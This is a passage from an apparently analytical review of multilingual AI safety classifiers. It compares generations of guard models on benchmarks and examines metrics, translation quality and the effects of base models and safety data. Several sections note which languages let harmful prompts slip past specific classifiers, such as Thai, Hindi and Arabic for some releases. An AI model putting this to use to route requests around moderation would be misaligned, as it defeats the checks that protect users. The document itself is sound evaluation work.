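Here pₒ is the observed agreement with human labels and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If 90% of test items are harmful, a classifier that flags everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. On RTP-LX, the original Llama Guard had the highest raw agreement of the ten language models tested, but came almost last on a weighted version of kappa. It wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless texts, so it may have scored well on raw agreement by rarely flagging anything. This could produce high agreement because the human annotators rated each prompt for eight kinds of harm, and a typical prompt probably contains only a few of them.

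False positive rates can also differ by language. *Aya Model* (2024), which introduced an open multilingual language model, translated harmless English prompts and ran an automatic toxicity scorer on them. The scorer flagged about 5% more prompts in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the ten other languages. On a test with only harmful items, the same tendency would look like better coverage of German.

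Even with a constant false positive rate, a gap can shrink by one measure and grow by another. Take an invented classifier whose recall rises from 98% to 99.5% in English and from 90% to 97% in another language:

| Invented example | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 1,000 harmful prompts, English | 20 | 5 |
| Misses per 1,000 harmful prompts, other language | 100 | 30 |
| Absolute gap in recall | 8 points | 2.5 points |
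| Ratio of misses | 5 | 6 |

The absolute gap falls by more than two thirds, and speakers of the other language are much better protected than before. Yet an attacker who translates a request out of English is now six times as likely to get past the classifier, up from five. The absolute gap is more useful for estimating how much harm gets through, and the ratio for judging how attractive the weaker language is to an attacker. Anyone who claims that the gap has narrowed should specify which measure they are using.

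### Disagreements about what counts as harmful

Scores can differ by as much between two English tests as between two languages. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 91.4 on prompts from Aegis, which has a strict policy, and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation test, which has a more permissive one. In loose mode, it scores 76.0 on Aegis and 81.3 on OpenAI's test. If a researcher took the English score from one test and the Thai score from another, much of the apparent language gap could come from the difference in policy.

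The Qwen team found that tests are less consistent with each other on prompts than on responses. Their explanation is that some test designers let borderline prompts pass and rely on checking the response, while others want to stop anything risky at the start. On PolyGuard-Response, a response test, Qwen3Guard-8B's gap between English and the less common languages is only about 1.5 points in either mode.

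A published average can overstate performance when it combines results from different policies. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8B model on seven English prompt tests, but it uses the better-scoring mode for each test. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86. An operator generally doesn't know which policy an incoming message will fit best, so the lower figure is closer to what a deployment would achieve.

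People within one country disagree too. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators label each item in the part of their test that asks for culturally inappropriate content. They marked items without a clear majority, such as criticism of the Thai royal family, as "sensitive". Because the guard models had only two labels, the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. They give reasons for this, but a different choice would change the scores.

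### Translated and native test items

Most multilingual safety tests consist of translated English items, and the quality of the translation can push the gap in either direction.

A mistranslation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. If the label stays "harmful", a classifier that correctly passes the new text is scored as having missed a harmful prompt. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations of prompts from MultiJail, a widely used test. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about medicine.

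Harmful text is also hard to translate by machine because many models refuse. Kavumba and colleagues used a translation model that didn't refuse, and a second model rated its translations of 71 prompts and 111 responses as bad. They replaced all but eleven of these with better translations. Seven people then labelled a sample of 200, and their labels for prompts matched those of the English originals 79.5% of the time. The annotators of the English originals had disagreed with one another about as much, so the mismatch is not mainly due to translation. A gap of one or two points on such a test is therefore hard to distinguish from noise in the labels.

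Translation by a modern language model has the opposite effect and makes a gap look smaller. Du and colleagues tested their 25 models on the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The models scored higher on the machine translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was significant in 12. On a reading test, the gap between Tamil and English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine translation. This is probably because language models translate closely, which leaves English phrasing that other models process easily.

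That experiment used reading and inference questions and a single translation model, so it doesn't prove that the same holds for safety tests, but the safety results are consistent with it. On PolyGuardPrompts, the models lost 4.4 to 7.5 points in the eight languages that the test's creators had translated. In four of the five languages that Du and colleagues added with a language model, the models lost only 0.9 to 1.9 points. On the human-translated version of RTP-LX, accuracy dropped by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. If an older classifier was tested on human translations and a newer one on machine translations, the gap would seem to shrink even if the two were equally good.

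Native speakers can write prompts about harms that no English test contains, but the results are harder to compare with English. For RTP-LX, they wrote 50 to 100 additional prompts per language that had to be free of profanity, specific to the culture and hard to translate into English. If the full set is used, these difficult prompts, which have no English counterpart, make up about 5% to 9% of the items in another language and account for part of the measured gap.

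Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers write each prompt on a local topic in both English and their own language, so that the two versions could be compared. The average gap on these prompts was 6.1 points, close to the 5.7 points on translated general prompts. Comparing a prompt with its own English version measures only the effect of the language, so the similar gaps don't show that local content adds little difficulty. If a classifier lacks information about a Burmese taboo, it will miss violations in both Burmese and English, and the gap will be zero.

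The requests for culturally inappropriate content best show that an almost negligible gap can separate two poor scores. On these, Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, had an AUPRC of 65.3 in the Southeast Asian languages and 65.8 in English, compared with 97.0 and 98.0 on the natively written prompts. The drop is partly due to how AUPRC is calculated. Random guessing gives a score equal to the share of harmful items, and counting sensitive prompts as safe lowers that share. But lack of local knowledge probably explains some of the drop too. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which tests guard models on the same kind of material, also finds that those trained on translated data do poorly.

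### Separating hard prompts from hard languages

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these influences with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the pupils are chat models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a right answer is a safe response, usually a refusal. In the formula introduced earlier, θ + δ is a model's robustness in a given language. Three kinds of difficulty make a safe response less likely: β for the prompt in English, γ for the language as a whole, and τ, the prompt-specific gap, for that prompt in that language.

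English is the reference, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. For other languages, the data alone can't separate γ from τ, because a language that makes all prompts harder looks the same as one in which each prompt happens to be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts, out of 315, that behaved most similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the rest, they assumed τ was near zero unless the data clearly showed otherwise.

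The study covered 16 chat models, each at up to four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of 10 languages, producing about 1.9 million responses.

English is not always the safest language, although measuring a simple gap from English assumes that it is. It was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand Bengali doesn't explain the difference, since only about 2% of the Grok responses in the languages checked showed incomprehension. English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on a second test, though the models with this result were partly different.

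Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap. Bad translations mattered more among the extreme cases, and the hot-wiring prompt had the largest gap. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. An average over hundreds of prompts can therefore be reliable despite some bad translations, but a claim about one prompt or one narrow kind of harm may not be. The ranking of individual prompts also depends on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with each of the other nine languages in turn, the lists of the 100 largest gaps overlapped only partly.

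The study measures refusals rather than classification, so its figures don't carry over to guard models. It also treats every prompt as harmful, which would make a model that refused everything look perfectly safe. A version for guard models would also need harmless prompts and separate estimates of false positives.

The formula still helps in reading a trend, because it shows how an absolute gap can shrink while a language's handicap stays the same. Suppose the sharpness factor α is 1 and a language always adds one unit of difficulty. A model that succeeds on 88% of English prompts then succeeds on 73% in the other language, a gap of 15 points. If a general improvement raises the English rate to 99.3%, the other language reaches 98.2%, and the gap is about 1 point. The handicap on this scale is the difference between the two languages' values of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate.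 For the invented classifier above, the absolute gap fell from 8 points to 2.5, but the handicap rose slightly, from 1.69 to 1.82.

### Conditions for a fair trend

A fair comparison tests every generation of classifiers on the same items, with the same translations, labels and rule for borderline cases. Using a benchmark with the same name isn't enough if one team adds languages or replaces translations. Later models may have trained on public items, so some of the test should stay private. Each language also needs enough items to measure small improvements. With 100 harmful items, a recall of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is larger than many of the improvements developers report.

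The classifiers should also have the same false positive rate. A tester can set each one to flag, for example, 2% of harmless English messages, then use that threshold in every language and compare recall to measure the gap that users would experience. Resetting the threshold so that the classifier flags 2% of harmless messages in each language then shows how much of the gap is due to poor discrimination. The harmless messages have to include some that resemble harmful ones, because much of the apparent transfer disappeared when Balani and Panda added them. For guard models that only output labels, the threshold can be applied to a score based on the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe", as in Tasawong and colleagues' test.

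The comparison also needs languages that are absent from the safety data of every model generation, and published averages seldom isolate these. The Qwen team cites its average for the 30 other languages, 83.9 in strict mode, as evidence of generalization to languages with limited training coverage, but this average mixes transfer with direct training. RTP-LX includes German, Portuguese and Thai, which the team doesn't list separately in its results and which each make up 2.5% to 3% of Qwen3Guard's training data. *CREST* has a more suitable design because it keeps most of its languages out of training and uses them for testing. Extending such a test to other guard models would require their developers to publish every language in their safety data, but the Qwen team's breakdown groups the smallest ones under "others".

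## Has the language gap narrowed from one generation of classifiers to the next?

Between 2024 and 2026, the gap narrowed a great deal in widely used languages, but not with every release. Meta and IBM each released a newer classifier that did worse outside English than its predecessor. Most published scores are for languages with plenty of text, so the trend in other languages is much less certain.

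### Six classifiers on the same two tests

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests old and new classifiers on the same items, using RTP-LX in 40 languages and PolyGuard-Response, a set of chatbot replies, in 17. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, first for English and then averaged over all the other languages.

| Classifier | Year | Base model | Languages in safety data | RTP-LX: English / others | PolyGuard-Response: English / others |
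|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 2024 | Mistral 7B | English | 93.9 / 42.7 | 74.5 / 62.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 50.0 / 46.5 | 69.7 / 65.5 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | English | 95.4 / 41.4 | 76.9 / 69.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 2025 | Qwen2.5 7B | 17 | 91.2 / 80.6 | 77.7 / 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | 8 | 37.6 / 41.8 | 66.4 / 52.6 |
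| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 2025 | Qwen3 8B | 13 named, plus others | 92.1 / 84.8 | 78.4 / 77.1 |

WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI and NemoGuard-8B from NVIDIA. Kumar and colleagues trained the PolyGuard classifier on their 17-language dataset.

On RTP-LX, English scores hardly changed, from 93.9 for WildGuard in 2024 to 92.1 for Qwen3Guard a year later. The average for the other languages roughly doubled, from 42.7 to 84.8, and the gap fell from 51 points to 7. If nearly all the prompts are harmful, recall outside English rose from around 30% to around 75%. On PolyGuard-Response, the gap fell from 12 points to just over 1, even though English improved by 4. On both tests, the gap narrowed almost entirely because scores in the other languages rose.

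Release dates don't predict the order well. NemoGuard-8B is newer than WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 but has the widest RTP-LX gap of the six. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which combine good scores with small gaps, had safety data in more than a dozen languages. Both also started from Qwen models, so this table alone can't separate the effect of the data from that of the base model.

The English-trained classifiers performed very unevenly across languages. WildGuard scored about 80 in Chinese and Spanish, 42 in Indonesian and 17 in Arabic, and NemoGuard-8B showed much the same pattern. Qwen3Guard scored 88 in Arabic. Much of the average gain therefore comes from languages in which the earlier models barely worked.

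Indonesian has improved too, but its score of 75.3 is still the lowest of the ten languages scored separately. This is surprising because Indonesian makes up over 5% of Qwen3Guard's training data, more than any language except Chinese, English and Korean. PolyGuard, whose 17 languages don't include Indonesian, scored almost the same, at 74.6. The Indonesian part of the test may contain more debatable labels.

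On RTP-LX, the language gap narrows only in Qwen3Guard's strict mode. In loose mode, its average outside English is 48.1, barely above WildGuard's. The narrowing is better established on PolyGuard-Response, where it appears in both modes.

These results also come from a developer testing its own product against its rivals. NVIDIA's *CultureGuard* provides a partial check by testing PolyGuard and the last two Llama Guards in nine languages. In the six languages for which both teams report separate scores, their scores for replies differ by at most three points, and mostly by no more than one.

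### Llama Guard 1 to 3

Meta's series is the longest, with four releases between December 2023 and April 2025. Verma and colleagues ran the first three on seven English test sets, which they had converted into 52 other languages and 20 encodings. Average accuracy rose from 39.5% to 51.9% and then to 63.0%. Those averages mix natural languages with ciphers, and a breakdown of the same results is more informative:

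| Accuracy (%) | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 69.9 | 41.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 | 62.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 24.7 |

The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages shrank from 29 points to 13 and then to 6. The first drop was larger, and it apparently came before Meta had added any multilingual safety data. Accuracy on encodings hardly improved until the third model, which still got only a quarter of them right.

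The overall averages imply that about 13 languages count as high-resource here and 40 as low-resource. More than 13 of the 53 languages have a large written record, including Polish, Swedish, Dutch and Turkish. Some well-documented languages must therefore be in the low-resource group, which makes its scores look better than they would for Amharic or Lao alone.

Another reason for caution is that five of the seven test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a model can raise its accuracy on them just by flagging more. Average accuracy on those five rose from 30% for Llama Guard 1 to 62% for Llama Guard 3, but on the two sets that also contain harmless text, it rose only from 64% to 67%.

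Meta's own tests suggest that the third model recognizes harm better than the second, rather than only flagging more readily. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the third release, the average F1 in seven languages other than English rose from 0.82 to 0.88, while the average false positive rate stayed at about 4%. Half of the F1 gain came from Italian, which rose from 0.68 to 0.87. German rose from 0.80 to 0.88, Thai gained about 0.01, and Spanish didn't change.

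English improved slightly more in the same tests, from 0.88 to 0.94, so the gap stayed at about 0.06. The comparison is loose, because the English figure covers only responses and the others cover prompts as well. The card also gives Llama Guard 3's recall. On prompts it was 94% in English and 90% in the other languages. On responses it was 93% and 81%, so the model missed harmful responses nearly three times as often outside English.

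These results are compatible with the much faster narrowing that Verma and colleagues found. Meta tested languages it supports that already had good scores. The wider test by Verma and colleagues included dozens of languages in which the first Llama Guard had failed most of the time, which left far more room to improve.

The pattern was different again on six tests that were multilingual from the start. The three models averaged 49.1%, 48.2% and 56.5%, so the second was no better than the first. The results also varied by kind of harm. On MultiJail, a set of dangerous requests, accuracy rose from 39% to 49% to 67%. On RTP-LX it fell from 49% to 35% and then recovered to 46%, and on Ukrainian toxic posts it fell from 54% to 52%.

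The Llama Guard series got much better at detecting dangerous requests in other languages but shows no comparable progress on toxic language. A plausible reason is that the hazard list for Llama Guard 3 covers crimes, weapons, self-harm and hatred of protected groups but has no category for ordinary rudeness.

### Two newer models that did worse

Llama Guard 4 came out in April 2025 with a newer base model and the ability to read images. It averaged 53.4 across all 17 languages on PolyGuard-Response, compared with 65.8 for Llama Guard 3. The score fell by 3 points in English and by an average of 13 in the other languages, so the gap between English and the rest grew from 4 points to 14.

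NVIDIA found the same decline in its nine languages. In Hindi, one of the eight languages Meta officially supports, the score fell from 62.9 to 44.6.

Meta's account is more favourable but points the same way on languages. project-free-llama's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, compares the two models as filters for responses on a Meta test set. From the scores and the reported changes, one can work out both models' results:

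| Meta's response test | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, English | 65% | 69% |
| Recall, seven other languages | 45% | 43% |
| False positive rate, English | 14% | 11% |
| False positive rate, seven other languages | 4% | 3% |
| F1, English | 53 | 61 |
| F1, seven other languages | 51 | 51 |

Between the two generations, recall improved in English but not in other languages, so the gap grew from 20 points to 26. Part of this gap may come from the threshold, because both models also flag far fewer harmless responses outside English. Llama Guard 3's recall in other languages is 45% on the newer test set, compared with 81% in its own model card. The newer test set must be much harder, so comparing scores across the two model cards would wrongly suggest that recall had fallen sharply.

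How Meta built the model may help explain the result. Llama 4 Scout is a mixture-of-experts model. In each expert layer, one block of parameters, the shared expert, processes every token, and a small router selects which of sixteen other blocks, the routed experts, also process it. This design lets a model store a great deal while using only part of it for each token.

Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Scout by removing the routers and all the routed experts, keeping only the shared expert. This reduced the model from roughly 109 billion parameters to a conventional model of 12 billion, small enough to run on a single GPU. Meta then fine-tuned it on safety data without further pretraining.

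Scout's shared expert had always run alongside routed experts, never on its own. If the routed experts stored much of what Scout had learned about less common languages, deleting them would reduce performance most in those languages. Fine-tuning on safety examples, most of them probably in English, would not restore that knowledge. The guard model would then have less of Llama 4's language ability than "built on Llama 4" implies.

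The pruning explanation is a guess. Another possibility is that the model had to learn more tasks than its text-only predecessor, since Meta trained it on about three text examples for every image example. But Meta also added multilingual data, some of it written by experts, which should have helped. Fine-tuning an unpruned model of similar size on the same data would show whether pruning was responsible.

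IBM's Granite Guardian series also got worse in some languages. When NVIDIA tested the 8-billion-parameter versions of 3.1 and 3.3, the newer one scored higher on RTP-LX in English (94.4, up from 91.9) but lower on average in eight other languages (76.2, down from 85.6). Scores for French and German stayed about the same, while Arabic fell by 14 points, Thai by 23 and Hindi by 26. Version 3.3 can reason step by step before it answers, but turning this on raised the average outside English by only one point and slightly lowered the Thai score.

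An operator who upgraded because of the English score would have got a classifier much weaker in Hindi and Thai than the old one. A newer release may therefore not have better coverage, even if it comes from the same developer and is the same size.

### OpenAI's moderation service and gpt-oss-safeguard

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced the text classifier behind its free moderation service for developers with one built on GPT-4o, a model that is now several generations old. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports a 42% improvement on a hard internal test in 40 languages, with gains in 98% of them. Scores rose by 70% in low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati. The biggest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old score), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

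Ratios like these are better evidence of how the old model performed than of how the new one performs. Because AUPRC cannot exceed 1, these ratios mean the old model scored at most 0.16 in Telugu, 0.18 in Bengali and 0.22 in Marathi, so it hardly worked in these languages.

The weaker languages improved more in relative terms, by 70% compared with 42% overall, but the absolute gap may not have narrowed. In a hypothetical case, if a language rose by 70% from 0.20 and English rose by 20% from 0.70, both would gain 0.14 and the gap between them would stay the same.

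OpenAI also reports that in nine languages, including Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, the new model scored higher than the old model did in English. This is solid evidence of better protection for people who write in those languages. It doesn't show that those languages caught up with English, because English scores improved too. In the other 30 languages, the new model presumably still did worse than the old model did in English.

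In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of text-only classifiers that anyone can download. Unlike the moderation service, they take a policy written by the operator and reason about whether a message violates it, so the operator can add a rule without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes one multilingual test, MMMLU, which consists of general-knowledge questions that professionals translated into 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. The smaller one scored 82%, 64% and 53%. These results are close to those of the general-purpose models OpenAI built the classifiers from, so the extra training did not damage their command of other languages.

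OpenAI notes that these questions do not directly assess classification. A model may know too little Yoruba to answer a question about anatomy but still recognize a threat, or it may understand a Yoruba message but misapply an English policy to it. The scores can still help identify languages where classification may be weak, since a 25-point difference between Spanish and Yoruba would be surprising in a model that read both equally well. More reasoning narrowed the difference only slightly, from 28 points at the lowest reasoning setting.

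OpenAI's series has one large improvement, in 2024. The later figures measure accuracy on knowledge questions rather than AUPRC on a moderation test, so they cannot be used to tell whether the trend continued.

### NVIDIA's move from one language to nine

The clearest narrowing by a single developer is at NVIDIA. NemoGuard-8B, which the company calls Safety Guard V2, had English safety data only. For its successor, V3, NVIDIA adapted and translated that data into eight more languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed the same. *CultureGuard*, the paper that introduced V3, gives F1 scores for both models on the same tests:

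| F1, English / average of eight others | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX, prompts | 97.3 / 62.6 | 96.2 / 90.9 |
| PolyGuard, prompts | 82.7 / 54.5 | 83.9 / 78.7 |
| PolyGuard, responses | 75.8 / 67.6 | 74.3 / 72.7 |
| NVIDIA's own test, prompts | 86.3 / 61.1 | 86.5 / 85.0 |

The English scores barely changed, while the gap fell from 35 points to 5 on RTP-LX and from 25 points to under 2 on NVIDIA's own test. The last figure is the most favorable because that test came from the same adaptation and translation process as the training data. The results on the three outside tests are strong enough to support the conclusion that the gap narrowed without it.

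NVIDIA also reports recall on MultiJail. V2 missed 57% of the harmful prompts in Arabic, 54% in Thai and 45% in Chinese, while V3 missed 11%, 9% and 7%. In English the miss rate fell from 8% to 4%. Switching from English to Arabic still roughly triples an attacker's chance of getting a harmful prompt past V3, compared with a sevenfold increase for V2.

All eight languages are in V3's safety data, so the table shows that NVIDIA closed most of the gap in the languages it chose to work on. The table contains no evidence about Swahili or Tamil.

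### Nemotron 3.5 and the languages of Gemma 3

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the card for a model released in June 2026, gives an RTP-LX score of 0.89. That is about twice the 42.7 (out of 100) that the Qwen team measured for NemoGuard-8B, a model about a year and a half older. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the 42.7 is an average over 40 languages. NVIDIA's own average for NemoGuard-8B on the same test is 66.5 over nine languages, and the choice of languages accounts for most of the gap between the two averages.

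Some of the difference also comes from how each team ran the test. For French, the Qwen team reports 72.5 for NemoGuard-8B, while NVIDIA reports 79.5 for the same model. A change of a few points between two teams' publications is therefore not enough to show a trend.

The Nemotron 3.5 card does not name the languages behind its average. If they are the nine that NVIDIA used before, or something close to them, the proper starting point is 66.5, and V3 had already reached 91.5 in 2025. On that assumption, progress since V3 has been small:

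| F1, averaged over languages | V2 | V3 | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
| RTP-LX | 66 | 91 | 89 |
| MultiJail | 72 | 95 | 95 |
| XSafety | 35 | 67 | 72 |
| Aya Red-teaming | 71 | 97 | 97 |
| PolyGuard, prompts | 58 | 79 | 80 |
| PolyGuard, responses | 69 | 73 | 75 |

Nearly all the improvement came with V3. Nemotron 3.5 gains clearly on XSafety, a broad test of harmful prompts, and its other scores change by no more than about two points. It has half as many parameters, though, and it also reads images and accepts custom policies. Operators get about the same language coverage from a cheaper model, which is some progress even though the averages hardly show it. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-content-safety* documents that the previous release already used this base model.

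NVIDIA has said that the guard model inherits about 140 languages from Gemma 3, but the model card lists only 12 supported languages, the nine of V3 plus Dutch, Italian and Korean. Some of the training prompts are synthetic. The human-written ones were all in English, and NVIDIA used Google Translate to translate them into other languages. The figure of 140 refers to the languages in Gemma 3's pretraining data. It is a hypothesis that the guard model can classify safety in all of them, and the same is true of Qwen3Guard and its 119 languages and dialects.

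The published scores can't be used to test that hypothesis, because they are averages with no breakdown by language. They range from 0.97 on Aya Red-teaming to 0.72 on XSafety, but a low average doesn't necessarily mean poor language coverage. V3 scored only 76 on XSafety even in English, so NVIDIA's policy probably differs from XSafety's definition of harmful content.

The list of supported languages has grown with little visible effect on test scores. An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* listed nine languages and reported scores of 0.90 on RTP-LX, 0.96 on MultiJail and 0.73 on XSafety. The later version lists 12 and reports scores 0.01 lower on each. These averages would not reflect an improvement in Dutch, Italian or Korean if the tests don't include those languages.

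A classifier with a high average can also lag in a language it supports. V3 averages 91.5 on RTP-LX but scores 84.0 in Thai, 12 points below English, even though Thai was one of the eight languages into which NVIDIA had translated its training data.

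## Is the gain owed to the base model or to the safety data?

Developers usually change the base model and the safety data together. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard differ in both, so either could explain why the gap on RTP-LX narrowed by 44 points. Several other comparisons change only one of the two, which makes them more informative.

### Larger base models with the same safety data

Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a single safety dataset for all of them. It also tests two sizes of ShieldGemma, a series of guard models that Google built on its Gemma models, presumably with the same data for each size. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), with Qwen3Guard in strict mode:

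| Classifier | RTP-LX: English / 30 others | Gap | PolyGuard-Response: English / 8 others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 90.2 / 72.2 | 18.0 | 75.7 / 72.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.6 / 79.8 | 11.8 | 79.3 / 77.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 92.1 / 83.9 | 8.2 | 78.4 / 77.0 | 1.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 / 51.6 | 24.2 | 51.3 / 46.6 | 4.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 / 58.2 | 17.9 | 53.9 / 50.3 | 3.6 |

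On RTP-LX, increasing model size helps much more in other languages than in English. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 2 points higher than the smallest in English and 12 points higher on average across the 30 other languages. Arabic gains 13 points and French only 3.5. Tripling the size of ShieldGemma makes no noticeable difference in English but adds almost 7 points in the other languages. *CREST* also reports that its larger version consistently beats its smaller one, and attributes the difference to capacity. A small multilingual model has to fit all its languages into few parameters, as Conneau and colleagues found with XLM-R.

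The rise of all scores toward 100 doesn't fully explain why the absolute gap shrinks. If nearly all RTP-LX prompts are harmful, the F1 scores can be converted to recall and then to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, Qwen3Guard's handicap falls from about 1.27 at 0.6B to 0.81 at 8B. In loose mode, the absolute gap narrows only from 36 points to 31.

On PolyGuard-Response, the 4B model is clearly better than the 0.6B model, but the 8B model is no better than the 4B. That test covers widely used languages, which a 4B model may already process well enough.

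Model size is only a proxy for a base model's multilingual strength, though. All the Qwen3 models cover the same 119 languages and dialects, so comparing them shows the effect of giving a model more capacity for those languages, not the effect of adding languages to a model of fixed size. Operators who choose small guard models to save money also give up the extra capacity of larger ones.

### Different base models with the same safety data

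Two groups have swapped the base model without touching the safety data. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on two models of similar size from different developers, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral's Ministral 8B, and on the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B. Their F1 scores on three tests were:

| Base model | RTP-LX: English / multilingual | OpenAI moderation: English / multilingual | MultiJail: English / multilingual |
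|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.3 / 83.2 | 74.4 / 69.5 | 93.9 / 86.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 87.3 / 79.6 | 74.9 / 70.5 | 95.7 / 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 92.3 / 71.6 | 69.3 / 63.0 | 94.4 / 73.6 |

Swapping Qwen for Ministral changes the gap by less than a point on the first two tests. On MultiJail, it widens the gap from 7.5 points to 12.6. MultiJail includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are not among PolyGuard's 17 training languages, so the choice of base model may matter more for languages the safety data doesn't cover. However, Kumar and colleagues ran each evaluation only once and don't give separate scores for those languages.

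Of the three classifiers, the small Qwen model has the best English score on RTP-LX and by far the worst multilingual score. An operator who compared them only in English would have no reason to avoid it.

Kumar and colleagues also trained each base model on different parts of their data. Their own test consists of translations from the same source as the translated training examples. On that test, replacing the translated examples with natural conversations lowered the F1 of all three models by 20 to 23 points, while swapping Qwen 7B for Ministral changed it by less than 2. On a set of outside tests, the same replacement changed the two larger models' scores by less than 2 points, so safety data has its greatest effect when it resembles the test.

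*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) reports the second swap. The paper introduced DuoGuard, a small guard model for English, French, German and Spanish, trained partly on synthetic examples that an earlier version had misclassified. The researchers trained three base models on this data. Across six tests, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 75.7 in English and 72.5 in the other three languages, Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 76.2 and 74.2, and Qwen2.5 0.5B averaged 74.9 and 72.8. Llama Guard 3 1B, built on the same Llama base but trained on Meta's data, averaged about 45 in all four languages.

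Changing the training data on the Llama base improved performance by nearly 30 points, while changing the base and keeping DuoGuard's data improved it by less than 2. But the comparison with Meta's model measures overall performance, which includes differences in policy, and Meta's model had almost no language gap to close. All four languages also have plenty of pretraining text in any recent base model, so a better base would help least with them.

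### The same base model with different safety data

NVIDIA's work on Llama 3.1 8B provides the cleanest evidence about data. Safety Guard V2 was trained on English and V3 on nine languages, and this change closed most of the gap in those languages. *CultureGuard* reports the average F1 over eight tests at each step. V2 scored 64.2, and machine translation of the safety data alone raised the score to 81.7, which accounts for 17.5 of the 20 points gained overall. Adapting examples to local cultures before translating them raised it to 82.8, and synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) and stricter filtering raised it to 84.2.

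The small effect of cultural adaptation doesn't show that local knowledge is unimportant. NVIDIA used a language model to adapt the examples in English, and the model sometimes returned them unchanged or altered only superficial details. Most of the tests are also translations, so local knowledge would improve scores on them only slightly.

NVIDIA also measured how well Llama 3.1 8B classifies without any safety training, when it receives only the instructions. These are average F1 scores on NVIDIA's own test in nine languages:

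| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| V2, English safety data | 63.9 | 79.0 |
| Translated safety data, nine languages | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| V3, full method | 85.2 | 85.5 |

English safety training made the model worse at judging prompts across the nine languages than it was with no safety training. V2 does well on English prompts, so the loss comes from the other languages. Llama could evidently recognize much of this harm before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on English alone didn't preserve that ability, at least at V2's threshold. This is a problem for the simplest version of the inheritance view, in which fine-tuning teaches what counts as harm and the base model supplies the knowledge of other languages.

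The safety data doesn't fully explain the gain either, because a guard model doesn't need examples in every language. NVIDIA trained further versions on 2 to 12 languages and tested them on 17. With English and Hindi alone, the average F1 on PolyGuard's prompts was 70.7. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 78.6, and adding eight more languages raised it only to 79.0. The four-language version had no safety data in 13 of the 17 test languages. A few varied languages seem to be enough to teach the model that the label doesn't depend on the language, and the base model's shared representations can then extend what it learned to other languages. However, the averages mix trained and untrained languages, and nearly all of the 17 are well-documented.

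DuoGuard reports a similar effect on a much smaller base model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. After training on English alone, the model scored 51.3 on a French translation of OpenAI's moderation test. Adding French examples raised this to 65.2. It also raised the German score by 12.9 points and the Spanish score by 7.4, although the training set contained neither language.

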